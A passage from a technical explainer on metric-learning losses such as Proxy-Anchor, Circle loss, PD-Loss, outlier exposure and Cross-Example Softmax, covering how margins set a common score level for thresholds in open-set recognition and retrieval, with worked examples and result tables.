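| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.04 | 4.90 | 34.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.04 | 1.95 | 14.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 34.6 |

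Proxy-NCA and CosFace give all three inputs the same loss. ArcFace gives the third the lowest loss, even though its negative score is 0.5. Circle loss gives the lowest loss to the second, whose scores are closest to their targets overall. It gives the first and third equal losses but different gradients. In the first, the pull on the positive score is about twice as strong as the push on the negative one (192 against 90), and in the third the strengths are reversed.

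Circle loss still combines its two targets in one logarithm, so it does not enforce them separately. A high positive score can nearly eliminate the gradient on a negative score that is too high. Suppose a negative score is 0.3, slightly above its target. The gradient pushing it down has magnitude 141 when the positive score is 0.75, but only 0.02 when the positive score is 1.

### How Proxy-Anchor fixes the level

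Kim and colleagues designed Proxy-Anchor to use more information from each training batch. Proxy-NCA takes one input at a time and compares it with all the proxies, whereas Proxy-Anchor takes one proxy at a time and compares it with all the inputs in the batch. Write *P* for the set of all proxies and *P*<sup>+</sup> for those whose class occurs in the batch. For a proxy *p*, let *X*<sub>*p*</sub><sup>+</sup> be the inputs of its class and *X*<sub>*p*</sub><sup>−</sup> the other inputs. With *s*(*x*, *p*) for cosines, the loss is

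$$L = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{p \in P^+} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{x \in X_p^+} e^{-\alpha (s(x,p) - \delta)}\Big) + \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{x \in X_p^-} e^{\alpha (s(x,p) + \delta)}\Big)$$

The scale *α* is 32. The margin *δ* is 0.1, so positive scores should be above 0.1 and negative scores below −0.1. These margins are absolute, measured from a cosine of zero.

Each logarithm combines two functions. The inner one is a log-sum-exp, which depends mostly on the hardest input, meaning the positive with the lowest score or the negative with the highest. The outer one is softplus, log(1 + *e*<sup>*z*</sup>), which is close to zero when *z* is well below zero and close to *z* when *z* is well above zero. A proxy's positive term is therefore small once its lowest positive score is well above 0.1, and its negative term is small once its highest negative score is well below −0.1.

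The 1 inside each logarithm fixes the level of the scores. Without it, if every proxy had at least one negative input in the batch, adding *c* to every score would lower the positive part of the loss by *αc* and raise the negative part by *αc*, leaving the total unchanged. The margin would only add a constant to the loss, so it would not affect training. With the 1 in place, the size of each sum matters relative to 1, much as the answers' scores in Zhai and colleagues' experiments mattered relative to a constant score of 0.

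For a batch with one input, Proxy-Anchor is the same as SphereFace2 with its bias fixed at zero, apart from how the two losses weight and scale their terms. In larger batches, how strongly Proxy-Anchor moves an input toward or away from a proxy also depends on how similar the other inputs are to that proxy. The loss therefore compares scores within each column of UniFace's matrix of photographs and people, which a common threshold also requires.

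| Loss | Shift invariant? | Margin | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-NCA | Yes | None | None |
| ProxyNCA++ | Yes | None | None |
| CosFace | Yes | Relative, in cosine | None |
| ArcFace | No | Relative, in angle | None, but high positive scores need a smaller lead |
| Circle loss | No | Absolute targets in a joint term | 1 − *m* for positives, *m* for negatives |
| SphereFace2 | No | Absolute | Learned bias |
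| Proxy-Anchor | No | Absolute | Cosine of zero |

Kim and colleagues developed Proxy-Anchor to speed up training and improve search results, not to give scores a common level. They evaluated the loss by recall, which depends only on the order of the scores. On CUB, with 100 bird species used for training and the other 100 for testing, a network with 64-dimensional embeddings reached a recall at 1 of 61.7%, compared with the 49.2% reported for Proxy-NCA. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the absolute margin, because Proxy-Anchor also weights inputs differently.

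Like SphereFace2, Proxy-Anchor can use inputs that belong to no class as negatives. *Smooth Proxy-Anchor Loss for Noisy Metric Learning* (Roig, Varas and colleagues, 2020) does this for web images with unreliable labels. A separate classifier estimates how likely each image is to belong to each class. If no class is plausible, training pushes the image away from every proxy. The full method, which also weights images by the classifier's confidence, improved recall at 1 by 3.29 points over ordinary Proxy-Anchor.

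### One proxy's batch

Take a single proxy and a batch of four inputs, two of its own class and two of other classes. The gradients depend on a quantity that Kim and colleagues call hardness:

$$h^+(x) = e^{-\alpha (s(x,p) - \delta)}, \qquad h^-(x) = e^{\alpha (s(x,p) + \delta)}$$

The size of the pull or push on an input's score is *α* times its hardness, divided by 1 plus the total hardness of all inputs of the same kind. The figures below omit the final averaging over proxies.

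| Input | Score | Hardness | Pull or push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.0000000002 | 0.000000006 up |
| Positive | 0.3 | 0.0017 | 0.05 up |
| Negative | 0.05 | 121.5 | 31.7 down |
| Negative | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 down |

Both positives are above 0.1, so they have almost no effect on training. The negative at −0.2 also has little effect. Nearly all of the training signal comes from the negative at 0.05, even though an image search would rank it correctly below both positives.

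If that input's own class scored 0.8, softmax cross-entropy with the same multiplier of 32 would give the negative score of 0.05 a push of only

$$32 \times e^{32\,(0.05 - 0.8)} \approx 0.000000001$$

Under Proxy-Anchor, the input's score with its own class has no effect on this push.

The other inputs in the batch affect how fast a score approaches the fixed level, but not the level itself. Suppose a third negative scores 0.2. Its hardness is about 14,800, so it receives a push of 31.7, while the push on the negative at 0.05 drops to 0.26. The total push from one proxy can never exceed *α*, and the hardest negatives receive most of it. Once training has lowered the score of 0.2, the push on the negative at 0.05 recovers.

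The scale *α* determines how sharp the boundary is. With *α* = 32, a lone negative gets a push of 30.7 at a score of 0, 16 at −0.1 and 1.3 at −0.2. With *α* = 4, the pushes are 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6, so the margin would barely show. The loss also divides each positive term by the number of classes in the batch and each negative term by the number of all classes. With 1,000 classes, of which 50 are in the batch, one proxy's negative term has a twentieth of the weight of its positive term, but there are twenty times as many negative terms.

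For the three inputs in the comparison above, each with two classes and a score gap of 0.4, the Proxy-Anchor losses are 3.2, 6.4 and 9.6. All three positive scores are well above 0.1, so the input with scores of 0.5 and 0.1 has the lowest loss because its negative score is closest to −0.1.

### How low negative scores can go

There is a limit to how far apart many vectors can point. Two vectors can have a cosine of −1, but three can only manage −0.5 with each other, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. For *K* vectors of length one, the squared length of their sum cannot be negative. Multiplying out that square gives *K* terms equal to 1 and *K*(*K* − 1) cosines between different vectors. If the average of these cosines is *q*, then

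$$0 \le \Big\lVert \sum_k p_k \Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \ge -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

If each embedding coincides with its own proxy, its negative scores are the cosines between proxies. These can all reach −0.1 only if there are at most 11 classes. With 110 classes, the lowest possible average is −1/109, or about −0.009. A lone negative at that score still gets a push of 30.3 out of a possible 32, so the negative term stays active however long training continues.

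The same geometry limits CosFace's margin, but with enough dimensions the largest relative margin is above 1 for any number of classes, far more than the 0.35 that CosFace uses. With too few dimensions it can be much smaller, for example about 0.29 for eight classes in two dimensions. If embeddings coincide with their proxies, Proxy-Anchor's target of −0.1 cannot be reached with twelve or more classes, however many dimensions there are.

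In real networks, the most similar classes are far above this average. In a 512-dimensional ArcFace network trained on about 10,000 people, Deng and colleagues found that a class vector's nearest neighbour was on average 72° away, a cosine of 0.32. There is even less room between classes if the embeddings use only a few of the available dimensions. *CouCE* (2026) describes this as a common problem with proxy losses and losses that compare pairs of inputs.

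### Embeddings that keep their distance from the proxies

The limit applies only when embeddings coincide with their proxies, and Proxy-Anchor does not require that. It would be satisfied with positive scores of 0.3, at an angle of 73°. Bangachev and colleagues build on a construction that uses this freedom. Take *K* vectors *W*<sub>*k*</sub> that point as far apart as possible. Shrink them by a factor *r*, and give them one new coordinate that is positive for embeddings and negative for proxies:

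$$x_k = \big(r W_k,\ \sqrt{1 - r^2}\big), \qquad p_k = \big(r W_k,\ -\sqrt{1 - r^2}\big)$$

The new coordinate contributes −(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>) to every score. With 110 classes and *r*<sup>2</sup> = 0.9, positive scores are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and negative scores are −0.9/109 − 0.1, or about −0.108. All the scores now meet Proxy-Anchor's margins.

This is the shared component that made cosine levels arbitrary under softmax, but with opposite signs in the embeddings and the proxies. It affects the softmax loss only by slightly shrinking the gaps between scores, but it greatly lowers the Proxy-Anchor loss. For a batch with one input from each of the 110 classes, the Proxy-Anchor loss is 7.6 if the embeddings coincide with their proxies. It falls to 4.4 with *r*<sup>2</sup> = 0.9 and to about 0.02 with *r*<sup>2</sup> = 0.625, where positive scores are 0.25 and negative scores −0.38. If the vectors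 could move freely, Proxy-Anchor would therefore push embeddings towards an angle of about 75° from their own proxies.

*Robust Calibrate Proxy Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (2023) reports that proxies trained with Proxy-Anchor can deviate from the real inputs of their class, and it proposes a correction. In the face recognition networks of Deng and colleagues, class vectors also deviated from the centre of their class's embeddings, by an average of 14° with ArcFace and 44° with softmax on cosines without a margin.

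Bangachev and colleagues proved that some separation is unavoidable when there are many classes. Their theorem covers losses with two sets of vectors, such as images and captions, that require positive scores to be at least some margin above zero and negative scores to be at least the same margin below it, as Proxy-Anchor does. If there are more matching pairs than dimensions, every arrangement that meets these requirements puts the two sets on opposite sides of a flat boundary. With 512-dimensional embeddings, Proxy-Anchor could therefore meet its margins for all 11,318 training classes of a product-search dataset only if all proxies lay on one side and all embeddings on the other. They also found this separation in all eight image–text models they tested, which Google had trained with the sigmoid loss.

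This affects how to choose a threshold. A score of 0.3 may indicate a strong match if embeddings and proxies have moved apart, and a weak one if they lie close together. The midpoint of Proxy-Anchor's margins, a cosine of zero, is a sensible first guess, but if training left many negative pairs with scores above −0.1, a threshold chosen on held-out data will probably be higher.

### A common level without a fixed point

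A loss can also make scores comparable without specifying a level in advance. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *PD-Loss*, use proxies to estimate two distributions in each batch, one of all positive scores and one of all negative scores. The loss rewards a large distance between their means and a small spread within each:

$$L = -\log(\mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(\sigma_{\text{pos}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{neg}}^2)$$

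Here *μ* is a mean and *σ*<sup>2</sup> is a variance. The full formula also adds tiny constants to keep the logarithms finite. The loss is based on the decidability index from biometrics, which divides the distance between the means by the square root of the average variance. The loss has no margin to set.

Adding the same constant to every score in the batch changes neither the distance between the means nor the variances, but adding different constants to different inputs' scores does change the variances. Suppose one input has a positive score of 0.8 and a negative score of 0.4, and another has 0.6 and 0.2. The means are 0.7 and 0.3, and the index is 4. If we add 0.1 to both of the first input's scores and subtract 0.1 from both of the second's, the means stay the same but the index drops to 2. Each input's gap is still 0.4, so the softmax loss would be the same in both cases. PD-Loss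 therefore requires all inputs to share a level but doesn't set that level, so a threshold has to come from data.

On the CUB test set, training with PD-Loss raised the decidability index from 0.91 to 2.19. The average distance between images of the same species fell from 0.60 to 0.47, while the average between images of different species rose from 0.77 to 0.82. After training, the standard deviations were 0.22 for same-species pairs and 0.04 for different-species pairs. If both distributions were normal, a threshold that accepted about one in 1,000 different-species pairs would accept roughly 85% of same-species pairs.

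Silva and colleagues compare the index only before and after training, so these figures do not show whether another loss would have separated the distributions as well. The test images also come from species that the network saw in training. PD-Loss had the best recall on a dataset of cars and competitive recall on birds and faces, but some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, recall at 1 was 76.3% with a temperature of 0.1 and 77.9% with a temperature of 1, and Silva and colleagues prefer the higher setting. Yet dividing all scores by a temperature scales the standard deviations and the distance between the means equally, so the temperature cancels out of the loss almost exactly.

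Means and variances also barely reflect rare, very high negative scores, which determine whether a system can keep false matches below one in 100,000. If one negative score in 10,000 is 0.9 and all the others are 0, the mean is 0.00009 and the standard deviation is 0.009, so the high score would hardly affect PD-Loss. Under Proxy-Anchor, that score would receive nearly all of its proxy's push in any batch that contained it.

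## How a margin can reach inputs that were never trained on

Proxy-Anchor lowers a rare high negative score only when the input that produced it appears in a training batch. Recordings from an unseen generator never appear in one, so if their scores are low, the network must have generalized from the generators it was trained on.

The reasons to expect that a margin will still help are mostly geometric. A fixed threshold encloses each class in a limited region. If the classes are compact, these regions can be small, so inputs from unseen classes can fall outside them. Whether they do depends on the network, and no loss on known classes can guarantee it.

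### Closed and open regions

Scheirer and his co-authors call the space far from all known examples "open space", because nothing there justifies assigning an input to a class. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues measure how much of it a classifier claims. Let *f* equal 1 where the classifier accepts an input as the class in question and 0 elsewhere. The open-space risk is

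$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

where *O* is the open space and *S*<sub>*O*</sub> is a large ball that also contains the training examples of the class. The risk is the share of the accepted space that lies far from those examples.

Suppose the examples fill a disc of radius 1 inside a large disc of radius 10. A classifier that accepts everything on one side of a line through the centre of the large disc accepts an area of 157. The examples cover 3.1 of that, so the risk is 0.98. A classifier that accepts a disc of radius 1.5 around the examples has a risk of 0.56.

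A margin alone does not lower this risk. The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, separates a class from its negative examples with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from both. This helps with inputs near the boundary, but the classifier still assigns everything on the class's side to that class, at any distance. In an illustration by Scheirer and colleagues, a classifier with dogs on one side of the boundary and frogs and birds on the other labels a raccoon as a dog. They propose adding a second, parallel boundary on the far side of the dogs.

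Li and colleagues make a similar argument for binary cross-entropy, claiming that it confines each class to a closed ball around its class vector, whereas softmax gives each class an unbounded region. But they treat inner products as if they were distances. With ordinary logits, the condition *w* · *h* > *b* holds everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, as in a support vector machine, so the region is still unbounded. Cosine scores do give closed regions, because they depend only on an embedding's direction. All embeddings then lie on a sphere, and a threshold cuts out a cap around each proxy.

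These caps come from the threshold, not the loss, so thresholding the cosines of a softmax-trained network also gives caps of the same shape. An absolute margin can help by making one threshold work for every class, and a higher threshold makes the caps smaller.

### How much of the sphere the classes claim

The system that Neamtu and colleagues trained with Proxy-Anchor to trace speech generators has 110 proxies in 1,024 dimensions. Suppose the embedding of an unseen recording pointed in a random direction. Its cosine with any one proxy would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√1024, or about 0.03. The highest of 110 such cosines is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero:

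$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{1024}} \approx 0.08$$

A threshold of 0.15 would reject all but about one in 12,000 random directions.

This estimate depends only on the number of proxies and dimensions, so it would be the same for a softmax loss and is not evidence for margins. It also assumes that the embeddings use all 1,024 dimensions. The table shows the share of random directions that would pass the threshold for at least one of 110 randomly placed proxies, in 1,024 dimensions and if embeddings and proxies varied in only 30.

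| Threshold on the cosine | 1,024 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | Practically 0 | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | Practically 0 | About 20% |
| 0.7 | Practically 0 | Under 0.1% |

In 30 dimensions, the highest cosine between a random direction and any class proxy is typically 0.44. A threshold of 0.7 would reject such a direction, but it is useful only if known inputs score above it, which requires compact classes. Proxy-Anchor's usual margin does not require scores that high, because the pull on positive scores fades soon after they pass 0.1.

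### Why unseen inputs are not random directions

The network places an unseen recording using the features it learned for separating the known generators. Negroni and colleagues examined which parts of the sound their network relied on and found that, for 38 of the 44 generator families, the most important learned pattern lay above 3,000 Hz. They link such high-frequency traces to the vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform. An unseen generator that shares its vocoder with a known one could therefore match the known generator's pattern closely, even if its other components are new.

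Their system also shows that closed regions are not enough. It measures similarity by

$$s = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}$$

where *d* is the squared distance between part of a recording's features and a stored pattern, and *ε* is a tiny constant. The similarity falls towards zero with distance, so any positive threshold encloses a ball. A similarity above 0.69, for example, requires *d* to be below about 1. The training loss also has separate terms that reward similarity to the right class's patterns and penalise similarity to those of other classes. Yet this is the network that mistook Veena for Orpheus. The separate terms have no fixed targets, however, so this is not a test of an absolute margin.

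A better reason to expect low scores is that a decoupled loss trains each proxy to reject many other generators. With 110 generators, each proxy is trained on negatives from the other 109, and a new generator is one more of the same sort. If each proxy wrongly accepted 0.1% of the recordings from a new generator, at most 11% would be accepted by at least one proxy. Softmax provides less of this training because it stops pushing a negative score down once the positive score is far enough ahead.

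But every training negative has a proxy of its own. When its embedding lies close to that proxy, its cosines with the other proxies are usually low, even if the network has not learned what rules an input out of the other classes. An unseen recording has no proxy of its own to pull it away from the others. It may also combine features of two known generators. An embedding halfway between two perpendicular proxies has a cosine of 0.71 with both, so it would pass any threshold below that.

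Neamtu and colleagues are more optimistic. In their two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the embeddings, recordings from unseen generators lie away from the tight clusters of known ones, and they conclude that well-clustered classes naturally give reliable estimates of unfamiliarity. But t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the plot is weak evidence about cosines. The system's threshold also came from recordings of ten other unseen generators, not from the margin.

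### Training on examples that belong to no class

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by training on outliers, meaning examples that belong to none of the classes. A decoupled loss such as SphereFace2 or Proxy-Anchor needs no change to use them, because an outlier is a negative for every proxy.

Softmax needs something extra, because its shares must sum to one. A simple solution dates from 1990, according to Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. It adds a class with a fixed score *α*:

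$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{\alpha} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The known classes can now all have small shares. The fixed score also removes shift invariance. With *α* = 0, logits of 9, 2 and 1 give the first class a share of 0.999, but subtracting 10 from all three logits lowers that share to 0.27.

Object detectors usually learn the score of the extra class from background examples instead. Dhamija and colleagues object that this forces all outliers into one region of the embedding space, however little they have in common. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* combines an extra class with yes-or-no outputs by adding a sixth output for outliers to a classifier of plant photographs. The study treats this as a rough upper limit for cases where developers know the outliers in advance and can label them. Adding a class disrupts a trained model's features, so training had to restart from a general-purpose network.

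### Outlier exposure

Another option is to keep the known classes and train the network to be undecided about outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used a uniform target, which asks for an equal share for each of the *K* classes. For a known input *x* and an outlier *x*′, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x')$$

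with *λ* = 0.5 for images. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a huge collection of web images and tested it on other datasets. At a threshold that caught 95% of the test outliers, the share of known images that the detector wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

The uniform target doesn't set the overall level of an outlier's logits. Logits of 9, 9 and 9 and logits of 0, 0 and 0 both give the lowest possible loss. A threshold on the softmax probability would reject both outliers, but a threshold on the highest logit might accept the first. *AOE* (2026) proves a limit on how far uniform targets can separate known inputs from outliers. Under certain conditions, targets less extreme than the uniform one reduce the separation less.

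Decoupled outputs make outliers easier to use, but in the one comparison that Hendrycks and colleagues report, they did slightly worse than softmax. Training with outliers raised the average AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a separate yes-or-no output per class from 88.8% to 97.1%, while the softmax classifier reached 97.8%. An extra reject class was also not competitive with the softmax classifier.

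### Giving outliers a level of their own

In the same year, Dhamija and colleagues proposed the same uniform target for outliers under the name "entropic open-set loss". In a network without biases, an embedding of length zero makes all the logits zero, which satisfies the target. Longer embeddings can satisfy it too if their logits are equal. To rule these out, the Objectosphere loss adds a penalty on the length of the embedding *h*:

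$$\lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert h \rVert,\ 0)^2 & \text{for known inputs} \\ \lVert h \rVert^2 & \text{for outliers} \end{cases}$$

The embeddings of known inputs should have a length of at least *ξ*, and those of outliers a length of zero. This strengthens the tendency of unfamiliar inputs to get short embeddings.

In one test, a network was trained to classify handwritten digits, with Latin letters as outliers, and then tested on unseen Devanagari characters. At a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 of these characters, softmax without outliers correctly classified none of the digits, compared with 44% for a background class, 87% for the entropic loss and 91% for Objectosphere.

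Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, put bounds on the energy *E*, the negative log-sum-exp of the logits:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\left[\max(0,\ E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\ m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\right]$$

For example, with *m*<sub>in</sub> = −23 and *m*<sub>out</sub> = −5, the log-sum-exp should be at least 23 for known inputs and at most 5 for outliers. (Both values are among those tried in the paper, which seems to print the two ranges the wrong way round.) Unlike cross-entropy, the energy penalty changes when the same constant is added to every logit. Logits of 9, 7 and 5 have the same cross-entropy as logits of 3, 1 and −1, but a smaller energy penalty if the input is known and a larger one if it is an outlier.

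Liu and colleagues also tried a single relative margin between the energies of known images and outliers. The difference could become stable, but the energies themselves did not settle. Training was more stable with two separate bounds. The unsettled energies are direct evidence that a relative margin can leave their level undetermined in practice as well as in theory.

Their main results are for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a threshold that accepted 95% of known images. The energy score let through 33.0% of unfamiliar images before the extra training and 3.3% after it. Outlier exposure with the softmax score let through 8.5%. (These figures use the opposite convention from the 9.5% above.)

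The gain still depends on the outliers in the training set. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows why by working out the best possible energy for each input. Let *p* be the probability that an input from the training mixture is a known example and not an outlier. For energies between the two bounds, the expected penalty is proportional to

$$p\,(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1 - p)\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$$

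which is smallest at *E* = *p* *m*<sub>in</sub> + (1 − *p*) *m*<sub>out</sub>. With bounds of −23 and −5, the log-sum-exp should therefore be 5 + 18*p*. An ideal network would thus estimate the same quantity as a plain two-way classifier that separates the known data from the collected outliers. Where the training mixture contains neither, the formula says nothing about the energy.

### Outliers unlike those used in training

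Training on one kind of outlier sometimes helps a classifier detect very different ones. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of house numbers with ordinary photographs as outliers, and it became better at detecting emojis and letters. The variety of outliers seems to matter more than their number. With ten classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier detected outliers with an area under the precision–recall curve of 78.5%. This rose to 85.1% with 30 classes, but only to 85.3% with 50. Adding noise to copies of the training images and using them as outliers did not help, because the network memorised the noise pattern.

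Dhamija and colleagues got less reassuring results. Training a digit classifier with letters as outliers protected it against photographs, but training it with photographs did not protect it against letters. They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the entropic loss, using half of CIFAR-100's broad categories as outliers. The table shows how many known images the classifier accepted and classified correctly when it accepted one in 1,000 unknown images.

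| Unknown test images | Softmax without outliers | Entropic loss with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of CIFAR-100 | 7.1% | 17.8% |
| House numbers | 29.5% | 23.4% |

The outliers helped against similar photographs and hurt against house numbers. Objectosphere avoided most of this problem and reached 33.9% on the house numbers.

Outliers usually come from a different dataset than the known examples, so the network can learn to recognise how the images in each dataset were made without learning what they show. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detection of other unknown inputs is then hard to guarantee. *BootOOD* adds that even a carefully chosen set of outliers may miss the fine distinctions needed for near-OOD inputs, and that accommodating many kinds of outlier can reduce accuracy on the known classes. To prepare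 for Veena, a developer would need recordings from other generators that closely resemble the known ones.

Training on outliers can also lower the network's confidence on inputs it should accept. In an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of the known classes with an altered appearance.

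### Synthetic outliers and adaptive margins

If no suitable outliers exist, developers can make some from the known data. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one method, MixOE, which blends known images with collected outliers to produce intermediate cases. Other methods create outlier embeddings directly, without making images.

Rathore, Gupta and Banerjee (2025), in *HIDISC*, blend the embeddings of two inputs from different classes, which produces the kind of in-between case that can pass a threshold for both. For a blended embedding *z* and class prototypes *p*<sub>*k*</sub>, the loss is

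$$\max\left(0,\ \gamma - \min_k D(z, p_k)\right)$$

where *D* is a distance in a curved (hyperbolic) space. Training pushes *z* away from its nearest prototype until the distance reaches *γ*, at which point every other prototype is at least as far away. The outlier thus acts as a negative for all the classes. The margin *γ* is adaptive, because it comes from a quantile of the distances to the prototypes and changes with them. Rathore and colleagues use this to leave room for new categories that the system should later discover, so good results on that task would not show that a threshold rejects unseen inputs.

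Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, place outliers just beyond the edge of each class. Their method, GCOS, finds the directions in which the embeddings of a class vary least and moves along one of them from the class average. It stops at a point stranger than 95% of held-out examples of the class but no stranger than the top 1%, using a distance that takes the shape of the class into account. For a known embedding *z* and a synthetic outlier *z*′, the loss is then

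$$\max\left(0,\ S(z) - S(z') + m\right)$$

where *S* is a strangeness score based on the energy. The margin *m* is the difference between the 95th and 50th percentiles of the known inputs' strangeness in the batch, so it widens when their scores are spread out. Adding the same constant to every strangeness score leaves this loss unchanged, but shifting a single input's score does not. Like PD-Loss, it therefore encourages a common level without setting one.

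Across four tests with subtle outliers, GCOS averaged an AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 92.0% for NCIS, which relies on an image generator, and 86.2% for VOS, an earlier method that draws outliers from the edges of bell-shaped class distributions. But when Karzanov and Detyniecki repeated GCOS with five random seeds, its average was 91.4%, slightly below that of NCIS.

Two of the four tests involve no new class. One uses known digits in new colours, and the other uses damaged versions of known industrial parts. The third test uses unseen dog breeds similar to the known ones. GCOS averaged 97.4% on this test over the five seeds, compared with the 99.3% reported for VOS. The fourth uses retinal photographs of unfamiliar eye diseases, on which GCOS averaged 76.6% and VOS scored 70.5%.

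GCOS also showed no clear gain over VOS on more distant outliers. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, both averaged 90.8% over four sets of unfamiliar images. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, GCOS averaged 78.5% and VOS 80.8%.

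## Search systems that need one threshold for all queries

A search system faces much the same problem as a classifier that meets an unknown speech generator, because the collection may contain no answer to a query. Veit and Wilber (2020), in *Improving Calibration in Deep Metric Learning With Cross-Example Softmax*, distinguish two ways to use the scores. A system can return the top few documents, which works when the searcher knows the right one exists. Or it can return only documents that score above a threshold, which is more useful when nobody knows whether a relevant document exists. If a language model writes answers from retrieved passages and the system always returns the best five, the model gets five irrelevant passages whenever the collection has no answer.

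### A separate offset for every query

Many search systems embed queries and documents as vectors and score each pair by cosine similarity. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) gives InfoNCE as a common training loss for them. It is softmax cross-entropy with documents in place of classes. For a query *q* with right document *d*<sup>+</sup>, a set of candidates *D* that includes it, and a temperature *τ*, the loss is

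$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{d \in D} e^{s(q,\,d)/\tau}}$$

The wrong candidates are mostly the right documents for other queries in the batch. All the scores in the formula belong to one query, so the shift invariance derived earlier for a single input applies to each query separately. The scores below are invented.

| Query | Right document | Best wrong document | Next wrong document |
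|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3, no answer in the collection | None | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The right document comes first for queries 1 and 2, and with a temperature of 0.05 both have an InfoNCE loss of 0.055. But no threshold works for all three queries. Accepting the right document for query 2 requires a threshold of 0.65 or below, which also accepts a wrong document for query 1 and another for query 3. A threshold of 0.75 avoids both errors but rejects the right document for query 2. Adding 0.2 to all of query 2's scores would make 0.75 work for every query, but it wouldn't change the InfoNCE loss, so training on that loss doesn't favor the change.

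Sheikholeslami, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing What Matters*, prove that such offsets can make a single threshold useless. Suppose we add one random offset to all of a query's scores, drawn separately for each query from a very wide distribution. The InfoNCE loss does not change, but whether a right passage for one query outscores a wrong passage for another now depends almost entirely on the two offsets, so the AUC (also called AUROC) across queries falls to nearly 0.5. Cosine scores cannot shift that far, but components shared between vectors can still give different queries different score levels.

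Models that match images with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, usually average two InfoNCE losses. One compares all captions for each image, and the other compares all images for each caption. Raising all of one caption's scores changes the first loss, so the model has less freedom than with the second loss alone, but a common threshold can still fail. Suppose one image scores 0.4 with its own caption. Two other images score 0.9 with their own captions and 0.6 with each other's, and all remaining scores are 0.1. Every right pair beats all other scores for its image and its caption by at least 0.3. With CLIP's multiplier of 100, both losses are practically zero, but any threshold low enough to accept the right pair at 0.4 also accepts the wrong pairs at 0.6.

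Recall at 1 does not measure any of this because it is computed one query at a time. To measure separation across queries, researchers put all query–document pairs in a single list. In the table, a right pair outscores a wrong one in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83. Another measure is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are right, and recall is the share of right pairs that the system accepts. Global average precision, a closely related measure, averages the precision at each right pair in the list. In the table, the right pairs come first and fourth, with precisions of 1 and 0.5, so the global average precision is 0.75. If each query had its own list, the average would be 1, and query 3 would not count.

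### Comparing matches with other queries' non-matches

Veit and Wilber's remedy, Cross-Example Softmax, makes each right pair compete with the wrong pairs of every query in the batch. With *s*<sub>*jk*</sub> for the score of query *j* with document *k*, and *N* queries whose right documents have the same numbers, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{e^{s_{ii}} + \sum_j \sum_{k \neq j} e^{s_{jk}}}$$

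where the scores already include the multiplier. In a batch of 512, each right pair competes with 261,632 wrong pairs instead of 511. The extra comparisons need no extra embeddings, because InfoNCE already computes all these scores.

If queries 1 and 2 from the table form a batch, again with a temperature of 0.05, the right document for query 2, at 0.65, now competes with query 1's wrong document, at 0.70. Query 2's loss rises from 0.055 to 1.42, and the average loss of the two queries is 0.74. Adding 0.2 to all of query 2's scores reduces the average to 0.11, so training now favours this shift, which had no effect on the InfoNCE loss.

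A variant called Cross-Example Negative Mining keeps only the highest-scoring half of the wrong pairs in the batch. It may keep all of one query's wrong pairs and none of another's, which concentrates training on queries whose scores are too high overall.

Veit and Wilber trained a text encoder and an image encoder on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million web images with captions, and tested them on another 12,559 pairs. The figures are averages of five runs. The baseline is InfoNCE in one direction, from captions to images.

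| Loss | Area under precision–recall curve | Recall at 1 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 14.6% | 25.9% | 61.1% |
| L-Softmax (relative margin) | 14.0% | 26.2% | 61.3% |
| A-Softmax (relative margin) | 14.1% | 26.2% | 61.5% |
| Cross-Example Softmax | 20.1% | 27.0% | 61.2% |

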